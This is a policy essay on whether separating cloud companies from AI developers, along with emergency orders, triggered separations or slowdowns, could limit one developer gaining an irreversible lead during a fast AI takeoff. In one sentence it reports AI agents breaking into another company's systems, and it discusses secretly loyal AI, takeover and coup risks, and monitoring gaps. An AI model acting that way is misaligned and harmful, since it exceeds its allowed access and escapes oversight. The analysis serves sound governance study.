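The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre, is concerned about intervention that comes too early. ICLE's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* points out that the most visible company in consumer AI is OpenAI, not one of the older technology giants. Partnerships, minority investments and cloud agreements can give a young company the money and computing power it needs to compete, so banning them could protect today's leading developers from competition. In comments to the White House,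 ICLE (2025) warned more generally that premature rules could stifle AI before anyone knows what it can do.

Separating an AI developer from its parent company could weaken competition. Google can pay for AI research out of its search profits and run its models on its own chips. If a court made it sell its AI developer, the number of developers would stay the same, but the new company might be a weaker competitor to OpenAI and Anthropic.

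### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Supporters and critics of separation are partly discussing different markets. Goldstein and Salib set aside vertical integration to focus on models. They say the chip and cloud markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and they take no position on how those markets will develop. They most sharply criticize regulating AI prices and quality, which separation would not do. Someone could accept everything they say about models and still want to separate models from the cloud.

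Some of their figures even support the idea. They use a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5, compared with perhaps $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for its users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. They conclude that training costs are not a serious barrier to entry. But if running models costs five times as much as training them, the largest expense is the computing power that cloud companies sell.

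Goldstein and Salib also imagine a future in which competition has cut AI companies' profit margins to about 1 percent. If nearly all of a developer's costs came from renting computing power, a price increase of little more than 1 percent would wipe out its profit. Strong competition between developers could therefore make each more vulnerable to its supplier.

They are more vulnerable when they have fewer suppliers to choose from. Akimitsu compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

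| Layer | Score |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |

Brookings and Akimitsu disagree mostly about whether to call the cloud market concentrated, and less about how it is divided. Brookings makes it sound more concentrated, saying that three companies control roughly two-thirds of it. Three companies with 21 percent each would contribute 1,323 points, which is most of Akimitsu's score.

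The score may also understate the problem for AI developers because it covers cloud computing in general. Training a large model requires many of the latest chips in one place, and fewer companies may be able to provide them at short notice. A developer in the middle of a long contract may have only one practical supplier.

Akimitsu argues more broadly that the tightest bottlenecks are further up the supply chain, under foreign or state control, where he thinks antitrust cannot reach them. If packaging limits the world's supply of chips, separating cloud companies from developers could change only who gets them.

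The two sides also disagree about whether fast followers protect customers. Brookings cites research finding that closed models, which their developers do not publish, have about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. It attributes this to switching costs. But revenue is a poor measure of competition from free products, because a free model can hold down the price of a paid one without earning anything. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for o3 and, a few months later, only $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable successor.

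Their argument about followers works best in a slow takeoff, when a model that is six months behind is still good enough for many customers. Followers need computing power too, which is why Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can solve the problem. Anyone can download an open model, but running it for millions of people requires a cloud company or a very large investment.

Cloud companies' records could settle part of this dispute. They would show which developers ordered chips, when the chips arrived and what each developer paid. If in-house developers regularly waited less than outside ones with similar orders, the case for separation would be much stronger. Records of customers' choices would help estimate s, the link between computing power and income. A regulator could start collecting both kinds of records now, before deciding whether to separate any company.

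### What the Bell decree changed

The best measurement of an antitrust remedy's long-term effects comes from a 1956 settlement with the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly. The government had accused Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The settlement, a consent decree, required Bell to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones.

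Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents owned by other companies. This comparison helps separate the decree's effect from the general growth of technology after the war. They found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version of the study (2017), they put the increase in follow-on innovation at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

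Compulsory access to a dominant company's technology can therefore help newcomers, and the benefits can last. But the decree did not increase innovation in the market the lawsuit was about. A likely explanation is that Bell remained vertically integrated and kept buying equipment from its own manufacturing business. An outside company could use Bell's patents for free and still have nobody to sell telephone equipment to. An AI developer with free access to a rival's methods but no chips would have a similar problem.

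This is only indirect evidence for separation, because it suggests that access to technology was not enough to open the telephone equipment market but does not prove that a breakup would have done better. AT&T's 1984 breakup is a closer test, but other measures also helped open the long-distance market, so it is hard to say how much the change of ownership did by itself.

Separation can also make customers worse off. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of separate monopolies produces less and charges more than a single integrated one. Suppose an AI service costs nothing to produce, and customers would buy 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar increase in price. An integrated monopolist would charge $50 and sell 50 units. If one monopolist sold computing power to another that sold the service, the first would charge $50, the second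 would charge $75, and customers would buy only 25 units.

AI developers compete with one another, so the second markup would probably be much smaller than in this example. The calculation still shows that separation is most likely to work when there is strong competition in at least one of the two layers. Separating the layers does not create that competition by itself.

### If AI's effects take decades

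The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main argument that AI will change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

They divide the process into three stages, which a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use that tool widely is diffusion. On their account, most progress in generative AI so far has been invention, with a little innovation, and widespread diffusion is still a long way off.

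The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects would not prove that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair because law firms could adopt AI slowly even if a surge later occurred inside a laboratory. The argument from diffusion is therefore better evidence about W, the time until a lead can no longer be reversed, than about the length of the takeoff. This window could stay open for decades, unless a company needed only one government's cooperation to gain a decisive lead.

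Slow diffusion would also change which companies had power. Over twenty years, a law firm's choice of AI might depend less on who had the best model than on who already supplied its office software. Narechania and Sitaraman ask whether a word processor could compete with Microsoft Office without a built-in system like ChatGPT. Separating the cloud from the layers above it would not stop a company from owning both a leading model and the software most offices use. A legislature that expected slow diffusion might need to separate models from applications too.

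If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a breakup that took ten years could finish well before it was too late. It could still fail if the former parent company kept giving priority to the developer it used to own, or if the court had separated the wrong two layers. A long case would also give the companies time to lobby against it and sign new contracts.

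## Fast takeoff: what a separation already in force could change

A developer needs customers, investors and new chips for years during a slow takeoff, but it might need none of them during a surge of seven or eight months. A lawsuit filed on the first day of such a surge would come too late to change anything, so only a separation already in force could matter.

### Why market structure might stop mattering

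Suppose a developer with a large stock of chips and enough cash for a year finds that its newest system can do all the work of its researchers. The developer keeps the system in-house, stops selling its older models and moves the chips that served customers into research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve its products and the other half for research and development. A developer like OpenAI could therefore nearly double its research computing by shutting down its products.

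From then on, the company could lose every customer to a rival's cheaper chatbot, and its research surge would not slow. Forethought's takeoff model includes software and a fixed stock of chips, but no customers, prices or rivals.

Ord warns that self-improving AI could advance too quickly for society to respond, or even for its developer to deliberate. A judge who learned about the advance from court filings would be even further behind than the developer's board.

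This is a strong argument against relying on a lawsuit that starts during the surge. It is much weaker against a separation that took effect earlier, because the market helps determine how many chips a developer has when the surge begins, how large its lead is and who its rivals are. An earlier separation also meets the timing condition, R < H + W, however short the window is.

### Who would control the explosion

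Davidson and colleagues argue that the company that starts with the most chips and the best algorithms could run a faster software explosion and reach advanced capabilities first. They compare this with two slower kinds of explosion, in which better software is not enough.

| Kind of explosion | What AI has to improve | Who controls it | Countries likely to be involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
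| Software | Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the semiconductor supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | Lower |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Owners of chips, algorithms, the supply chain and much of heavy industry | United States and its allies, China, Gulf states, many others | Lowest |

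A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the AI chips and most of the leading developers. If it went far enough, one company could end up with most of the power. If progress also depended on better chips, the leader would need the cooperation of companies like TSMC and ASML, and would have to wait for the chips to be made. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that manufacturers would need 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power plants and construction companies, so it would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly.

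More companies would hold power in the two slower explosions, but often only one or two at each step. Akimitsu finds that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and that Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge chip manufacturing. Each of the leader's suppliers at these steps could stop it, which may restrain it more than ordinary competition would. But governments can also use such bottlenecks, as China did when it banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

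The most useful place to separate the industry therefore depends on the kind of explosion. In a software explosion, existing chips matter most, so the important separation is between cloud and models. In an AI-technology explosion, a developer that owned a leading chip designer would need the cooperation of one fewer outside company, so separating chips from models might matter more. Both separations could matter in Davidson and colleagues' bumpy scenario, in which software progress surges, then stalls until better chips arrive.

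### What halving the leader's chips would do

The growth law from the earlier worked example gives a rough estimate of how much chips matter in a software explosion. The number of AI researchers a developer can run is proportional to its chips multiplied by its software level. Halving the chips therefore halves research labour at any given software level. This multiplies the software growth rate by (1/2)^λ, so each doubling of software takes 2^λ times as long.

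In that example, with λ at 1, the formula reached infinity, or diverged, after 9.2 months. With half the chips, that takes 18.3 months.

Crowding among researchers reduces the effect of halving the chips. If λ is 0.5 and r stays at 1.2, halving them makes every interval about 1.4 times as long. Crowding also slows the acceleration of progress, so the surge takes longer even with all the chips.

| λ | Thousandfold gain, all chips | Thousandfold gain, half the chips | Divergence, all chips | Divergence, half the chips |
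|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 months | 12.6 months | 9.2 months | 18.3 months |
| 0.5 | 7.8 months | 11.1 months | 17.8 months | 25.2 months |

Forethought sets λ at 0.6 but knows of no good evidence for the value. At that value, halving all of a developer's chips, including those it uses for experiments, would make the surge about 1.5 times as long. In the median case, three years of progress would then take about a year instead of seven or eight months.

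A delay of a few months could change which developer finishes first, though it would be too short for a court to order a breakup. With λ at either 1 or 0.5, a follower three months behind would draw level by the point of divergence if the leader had about a quarter fewer chips.

The effect also depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, a question Whitfill and Wu could not settle. In their pessimistic model, where only near-full-size experiments count, a developer with half the chips could run as many experiments as before if it also halved the computing power it used to train its largest model. Its model would be weaker, but its research might not slow much. If it instead had to match a rival's larger model, it would have far fewer chips left for experiments.

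### Renting the same chips

Separation changes who owns the chips but does not halve the number any developer can use, since a developer that leaves its parent company can rent the chips it used before. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power that five leading developers used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column applies the growth law with λ = 1, assuming that all five started a surge that month with equally good software and that OpenAI needed 9.2 months.

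| Developer | Chips in use | Main owner of the chips | Months to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud companies | 9.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies | 13.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company | 16.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Parent company | 26.0 |

These estimates are uncertain. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million chips, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI. The numbers also change quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate, losing half its chips would set a developer back only about six months. Even so, the developer with the highest estimate owns very little of its hardware, which shows that a company can use a great many chips without owning them.

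There are also plenty of chips to rent. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that much of the world's supply goes to users other than the leading developers. If a court separated DeepMind from Google, DeepMind could sign a contract to keep using its present chips and look for more elsewhere.

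A government could produce the delays in the calculation only by limiting how many chips one developer could use, which is a different rule from separation. The spare supply may not last, however. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers could take a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years. A developer that wanted to expand suddenly would then have to take chips from its rivals, and cloud companies' terms of sale would matter more.

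### What an outside owner could do

When the same company owns the chips and the algorithms, its chief executive can start a surge without asking anyone. A developer that rents chips has a supplier that could cut it off or tell the government what it was doing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the leading project would be more powerful the less it relied on outsiders during an intelligence explosion. Separation would make a developer that now uses its parent's chips rely on at least one outsider.

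It would also have to pay that outsider. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or more than $4 billion a month. If a developer with similar costs closed its products to free their chips, it would lose its revenue and still owe about $37 billion over nine months. It would need to cover that from savings or from investors, who might ask why it had stopped selling its products, while a developer inside a cloud company would have to convince only its parent.

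The cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer also controls new deliveries, which Forethought's model leaves out. If deliveries quadrupled the developer's computing power each year, it would have nearly three times as much after nine months. The cloud company could slow the surge by delaying those deliveries, even if it left existing machines running.

Contracts could prevent this, because a landlord that cut off a paying developer could face a large claim for damages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long-term agreements. A developer with several landlords would also keep most of its chips if one of them refused. With λ at 1, losing a third of its chips would make the remaining surge 1.5 times as long.

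The cloud company might also not know that a surge had begun. It can measure electricity use and network traffic, but it may not be able to see what the developer is computing. It might notice if traffic to the developer's users suddenly fell, but the developer could have moved those users to another cloud company. Even if it knew its chips were doing research, it would not know how quickly the research was progressing.

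A government could order the cloud company to keep supplying the developer, or to give it more chips. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) predicts that the American government will work closely with any company that is building human-level AI. If so, the cloud company would be reporting the surge to a government that already knew about it and might want it to continue. The report would be more useful if the government was trying to restrain the developer, or if some officials did not know what others had agreed to.

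Separation could even weaken a cloud provider's motive to refuse service. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google and also runs its own AI developer, so it would have a commercial reason to cut off a rival that was pulling ahead. An independent cloud company would mainly want the rent. It might still cut off a customer out of fear of what that customer could become, but that is a lot to expect from a company with only partial information and a contract to honour. A separation order could make such a step more likely by requiring contracts that let the provider inspect how its customers use the chips and suspend service in an emergency.

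### Closer rivals at the start of the surge

Separation might do more through its effects in the years before the surge. In the earlier example of rationing, a separation after two generations of models stopped a cloud company from withholding chips from its own developer's rival. Suppose a surge begins in the fourth generation, with both developers starting on the same day with equally good software. With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, the rival's share of chips translates into these differences:

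| How strongly income depends on computing power (s) | Separation? | Rival's chips, as a share of the leader's | Extra time the rival needs to reach divergence | Leader's software advantage with three months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 66% | 4.7 months | 24 times |
| 0.5 | Yes | 92% | 0.8 months | 2.5 times |
| 1 | No | 41% | 13.2 months | 117 times |
| 1 | Yes | 64% | 5.2 months | 28 times |

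In the upper half of the table, the earlier separation cuts the leader's advantage over the rival from 24 times to 2.5 times. The rival would still be behind, but it might have a system good enough to find weaknesses in the leader's software or to protect other people's networks. This is the best reason to think an existing separation could matter in a fast takeoff, but it depends on the rationing, for which there is little direct evidence.

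Separation might also shorten the lead if the in-house developer had gained it by getting new chips first or by knowing what its rivals were buying. With equal chips and three months left, cutting a three-month lead to one month would reduce the leader's advantage in effective compute from 64 times to less than six times.

Rivals of similar ability could limit a leader's power in other ways. Forethought points out that competing developers have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. Its paper on coups recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This only works if several providers have systems that are good enough.

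Even if developers started closer together, the leader could pull away within months. A leader that discovered a much better training method and kept it secret would pull ahead of rivals with equal chips. It could also rent most of the spare capacity on the market. An integrated cloud company might have kept that capacity for its own developer, while an independent one would have a strong incentive to rent it to the highest bidder. With λ at 1, doubling the leader's chips would halve its remaining time.

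The government could also merge the leading developers into one national project, or pool their chips, because it feared losing to China. Separation would then have preserved several companies only until the government combined them. A developer that had left a rich parent company might also enter the surge with less money and fewer chips than if it had stayed. This is a serious possibility for Google DeepMind, which may have as many chips as OpenAI.

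### Would closer rivals leave less time for safety?

If separation shortens the leader's lead, it also leaves the leader less time to spend on safety without being overtaken. In the upper half of the table, a leader with the in-house advantage could pause for 4.7 months and still finish level with its rival, but after separation it could pause for less than a month.

Forethought's paper on a single western project explains why such a pause could be valuable. Racing makes it harder to invest in safety and to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work may be especially useful. Preventing AI takeover, theft and coups takes time, so having less of it raises the risk of all three. Having more developers near the front also increases the chance that one of them makes a dangerous mistake. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the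 dangers of a single leading project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

However, a leader with months to spare might use them to get even further ahead or to strengthen its position with the government, rather than to work on safety. If it made its systems secretly loyal to its chief executive, fewer outsiders would be able to detect the loyalty. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* describes a milder form of this concentration in Anthropic's Glasswing, a programme to strengthen critical organisations' defences before the company deployed a model with much better hacking abilities. The programme was useful, but it let a few private actors decide who could prepare.

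Forethought also argues that competition can produce a race to the top. Developers may examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. These incentives would probably be weaker during a secret surge, because rivals couldn't examine the new system and customers couldn't reward a company for the safety of something it isn't selling. Regulation could still slow all the developers at once, but it would have to be in place before the surge.

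Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that combining all western AI development in one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. But it compares one project with several, which is a much larger difference than separating cloud companies from developers would make, since separation would leave roughly the same number of developers. Separation might therefore increase racing only slightly, unless it also made the developers much more equal.

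A larger American lead over China could allow American developers to slow down later, but trying to gain that lead by combining them might prompt China to combine its own developers. Separation would do little to widen or narrow the lead if it left American developers renting the same chips.

A developer with a lead of a few weeks could pause safely only if its rivals paused too, and antitrust law might discourage them from agreeing to pause together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter leading developers from cooperating on safety. It quotes Anthropic's statement that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on standards. A government that separated these companies to encourage competition would also need to tell them, before a surge began, which safety agreements it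 would allow.

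## Shortening the remedy or slowing the takeoff

A contested breakup takes five to ten years, while a fast takeoff would probably leave one to three years to act. A government could narrow that gap by speeding up the remedy or slowing the takeoff. The quickest legal tools work within weeks or months, but they mostly restrain a company's conduct rather than change its ownership. Slowing AI development was a fringe idea until recently, but in 2026 the chief executives of several leading developers endorsed it.

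### Emergency orders

A preliminary injunction is a court order that preserves the existing situation until a trial. An American judge normally asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the hardships to the two sides compare, and what the public interest requires. A decision can come within weeks. In October 1997, for example, the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by forcing computer makers to take its web browser along with Windows. Judge Jackson issued a preliminary injunction seven weeks later. An appeals court reversed it the following June, partly because he had not warned Microsoft that he might issue one.

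An irreversible lead could count as irreparable harm, but the plaintiff would have to show that the harm is likely, and expert witnesses would probably disagree about whether a takeoff had begun. A preliminary injunction is also meant to preserve the existing situation during a case. It could realistically stop a cloud company from cutting off a rival developer's access to chips, but it would be very unlikely to make the company sell its own developer.

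The European Commission can order interim measures without going to court if it finds what looks like an infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In June 2019 it opened a case against Broadcom, which makes chips for modems and television set-top boxes, over contract terms that pushed customers to buy almost exclusively from it. In October, less than four months later, the Commission ordered Broadcom to stop applying those terms and gave it 30 days to comply. The Commission had not used this power for 18 years. Broadcom settled the case a year later.

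National authorities can be quicker. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about a month after it began considering interim measures. Such an order could come during a surge of seven or eight months if someone recognised the abuse early. But the orders against Meta and Broadcom changed only contract terms, and neither company had to sell anything.

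### Merger review

American agencies can challenge an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so they don't have to wait for the buyer to cause harm. Companies must report large deals and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. If the agencies ask for more information, the whole review often takes about a year.

Merger review can keep two layers of an industry under separate ownership. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. The challenge succeeded within 17 months of the announcement, and no merged company had to be broken up.

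This tool applies only to deals, so it cannot reach a developer that a cloud company built for itself. Companies can also structure their deals to avoid review. The economist Caffarra (2024) writes in *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* that the large technology companies' investments in AI developers "have been deliberately lawyered to remain minority stakes without formal control". Microsoft invested $12 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 without a formal merger filing. Britain's competition authority began looking at the partnership in December 2023 and took 15 months to decide that it had no power to review it.

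### Rules made in advance

The European Union's Digital Markets Act is the best recent test of how quickly an ex ante rule can work. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", which are very large platforms that meet set thresholds for size and number of users. The main dates were:

- December 2020: the Commission proposed the law.
- September 2022: the European Parliament and the Council signed it.
- September 2023: the Commission named the first gatekeepers.
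- March 2024: those gatekeepers had to comply.
- April 2025: the Commission issued the first fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

Companies had to change their conduct three years and three months after the proposal, and the first fines came thirteen months after that. This is faster than a contested breakup, but the Act mainly regulates conduct. The Commission can consider a structural remedy only after a gatekeeper has broken the rules systematically, which normally means three violations in eight years. Caffarra pointed out in 2024 that the Act did not yet impose any specific obligations on cloud companies. Given the time needed to write and implement any rule, she thought it "entirely unrealistic" to expect regulation to disperse the power of companies that already owned the right assets.

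Two American statutes from the 1930s changed ownership at very different speeds. The Glass-Steagall Act of June 1933 gave banks one year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. Senator Carter Glass had introduced a version of the bill in January 1932, so it took about two years and five months to get from bill to separation. The crash had left the banks in a weak position to resist. Two of the largest, National City and Chase, announced before the Act passed that they would give up their securities affiliates.

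The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 took much longer to carry out. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission to reduce most companies that controlled scattered electricity and gas businesses through layers of subsidiaries to a single connected system each. Many companies refused even to register. The Supreme Court upheld the registration rules in 1938 and the main breakup provision in 1946, and the commission finished most of the work only in the early 1950s, more than fifteen years after the Act.

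Glass-Steagall set a fixed deadline and a rule that a banker could apply to his own firm. The utilities law required a separate decision on what each company could keep. A statute separating cloud computing from AI models could copy the deadline, but the rule would be harder to write, and the companies would be much richer and more popular than banks were in 1933. Two and a half years is therefore more of a best case than a forecast.

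### A separation order that waits for a trigger

A legislature might be more willing to require a separation that would take effect only if AI began to do most AI research. This design is hypothetical. The nearest published idea is enforced pauses when systems reach set levels of capability, which Ord lists among possible restrictions on self-improving AI. Those pauses would stop development without changing who owned the developer.

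Suppose Congress required every cloud company that owned a leading developer to file a separation plan and keep it current. Once AI did half of the developer's research, an independent trustee would take over the parent's voting rights within two weeks, and a sale would follow within a year. Before the takeoff, lawmakers and companies would already have argued about the boundary between layers, the possible buyers and the supply contracts. Most of the remedy lag would then fall within the head start, H, leaving only the last steps for the window.

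Similarly, under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can make a large financial company sell assets if the company poses a grave threat to financial stability and milder measures would not be enough. Two-thirds of a council of regulators must agree. The Act allows about four months for notice, a hearing and a final decision. Regulators have never used this power. Because it depends on officials' judgement, a company cannot easily game the trigger, but officials can easily postpone the decision.

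A numerical trigger has the opposite problem. Anthropic's reported share of AI-led research rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A straight line through those two figures reaches 50 percent five months later, while an S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches it in about six weeks. A regulator who checked every six months could find the share near zero at one visit and well past the threshold at the next.

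That share is a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing, so a trigger would need a second measure. Chan and colleagues would also track how fast algorithms improve, though they acknowledge that a precise definition of an intelligence explosion is left to future work. A trigger that required both high automation and unusually fast progress would produce fewer false alarms but go off later.

Someone outside the company would have to do the measuring. Chan and colleagues suggest that accredited private auditors or government evaluators could work inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power plants. Anthropic has voluntarily started working with such evaluators. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says evaluators at the leading developers are not getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly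 because the developers want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If the measurement could lead to a company being separated from its owner, a public agency should pay for it.

A company near the threshold could stay under it by having an employee approve each experiment and calling the work human-led, or by moving its most automated research to a contractor. It could also dispute the measurement in court and ask for a preliminary injunction of its own. Its claim of irreparable harm would be strong because a forced sale is so hard to undo.

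The separation itself could not happen in weeks unless the developer was already a distinct company. An in-house AI developer may share staff, code, data and chips with its parent, and AT&T needed two years to divide similar things, even with everyone's cooperation. Regulators can sell a failed bank in weeks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had a buyer for most of Silicon Valley Bank 17 days after it collapsed on 10 March 2023. But deposits and loans are standard products, and the agency agreed to share some of the losses.

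Changing who is in charge takes less time than dividing assets. In August 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its purchase of Grail, which makes a cancer test, without waiting for the European Commission's approval. Ten weeks later the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate under an independent manager. Illumina did not spin Grail off until June 2024, and that September the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction over the deal. A triggered order could plausibly put an independent manager in charge of an AI developer within weeks. The parent company would then lose its say over how the developer used its AI systems, which matters a great deal in a fast takeoff. But the parent would still profit from the developer's success until the sale, so it would have a reason to give the developer preferential access to chips.

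### Slowing the takeoff

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their tools before an intelligence explosion and use them as evidence comes in. They suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can grow in a given period. Governments would also work out procedures with AI companies and data-centre operators for pausing specific research workloads. An independent cloud company might be more willing to carry out such a pause than one that owned the developer, which is a reason for separation unrelated to prices.

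A speed limit would buy time and also limit the advantage a lead gives. If no developer could increase its effective compute more than tenfold a year, the recent pace, then three years of progress at that pace would take at least three years. A developer with a three-month lead would still have about 1.8 times the follower's effective compute, instead of the 64 times it would have on the accelerating path with three months left. The limit would be hard to enforce, because regulators would need a measure of capability that developers could not easily dispute. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse this power by slowing down every developer except one it favoured.

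The idea has support inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety research. Extra time would have the same effect on the timing condition whether it came before the takeoff, lengthening H, or during it, lengthening W.

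In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exception for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

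As a rough illustration, suppose each new model takes three months to build and is worth a year of progress at the recent pace. Three models in a row would deliver three years of progress in nine months. If the developer had to wait 60 to 90 days before each round of research, the same progress would take 15 to 18 months. Anthropic's 14 days would add only six weeks. The actual delays may be shorter, because the developer's older models could keep working during the wait. The law would also have to specify how much a developer could improve an existing model before it counted as a new one.

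The actual pauses of 2026 were shorter still. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists a pause in reinforcement learning and another in work on OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI said in August that it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay and that he would extend it if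 he was not satisfied by January.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and they are for Anthropic, which could lose a good part of any lead. But six weeks is only about 2 percent of the time the shortest likely breakup would take. One company's pause also doesn't slow the others. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

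### Would a year or two be enough?

Suppose the government acts on the first day of a fast takeoff and the window is two years, the middle of the more likely range. A slowdown of one or two years would extend the window to three or four years. The table compares both cases with the time each tool takes, based on the historical examples above.

| Tool | Time from first legal step | In time without a slowdown? | In time with one or two more years? |
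|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction | Weeks to months | Yes, for conduct | Yes, for conduct |
| EU interim measures | One to four months | Yes, for conduct | Yes, for conduct |
| Merger review | About a year | Yes, if there is a deal | Yes, if there is a deal |
| Separation statute with a fixed deadline | 2 years 5 months | No | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act | 3 years 3 months to compliance | No | Only with two more years |
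| Contested breakup | 5 to 10 years | No | No |
| Separation statute with case-by-case decisions | More than 15 years | No | No |

An extra year or two therefore matters most for a statute with a fixed deadline. The emergency tools don't need the extra time, and a contested breakup would take too long even with it. A legislature could get the same benefit by introducing its bill a year before the takeoff, but it would have to know when the takeoff would start.

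A mandatory slowdown also needs a law, which takes time to pass. The 1933 Act came 17 months after Glass's 1932 bill, and the EU signed the Digital Markets Act 21 months after proposing it. If Congress started work on a slowdown law on the first day of a seven-month surge, the surge would probably be over before the vote. An agreement among the developers could be much quicker, but it might be illegal.

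### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

A company can pause without anyone's permission, but competitors that agree to pause together may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that regulators or private plaintiffs could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thinks antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

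Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who said that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

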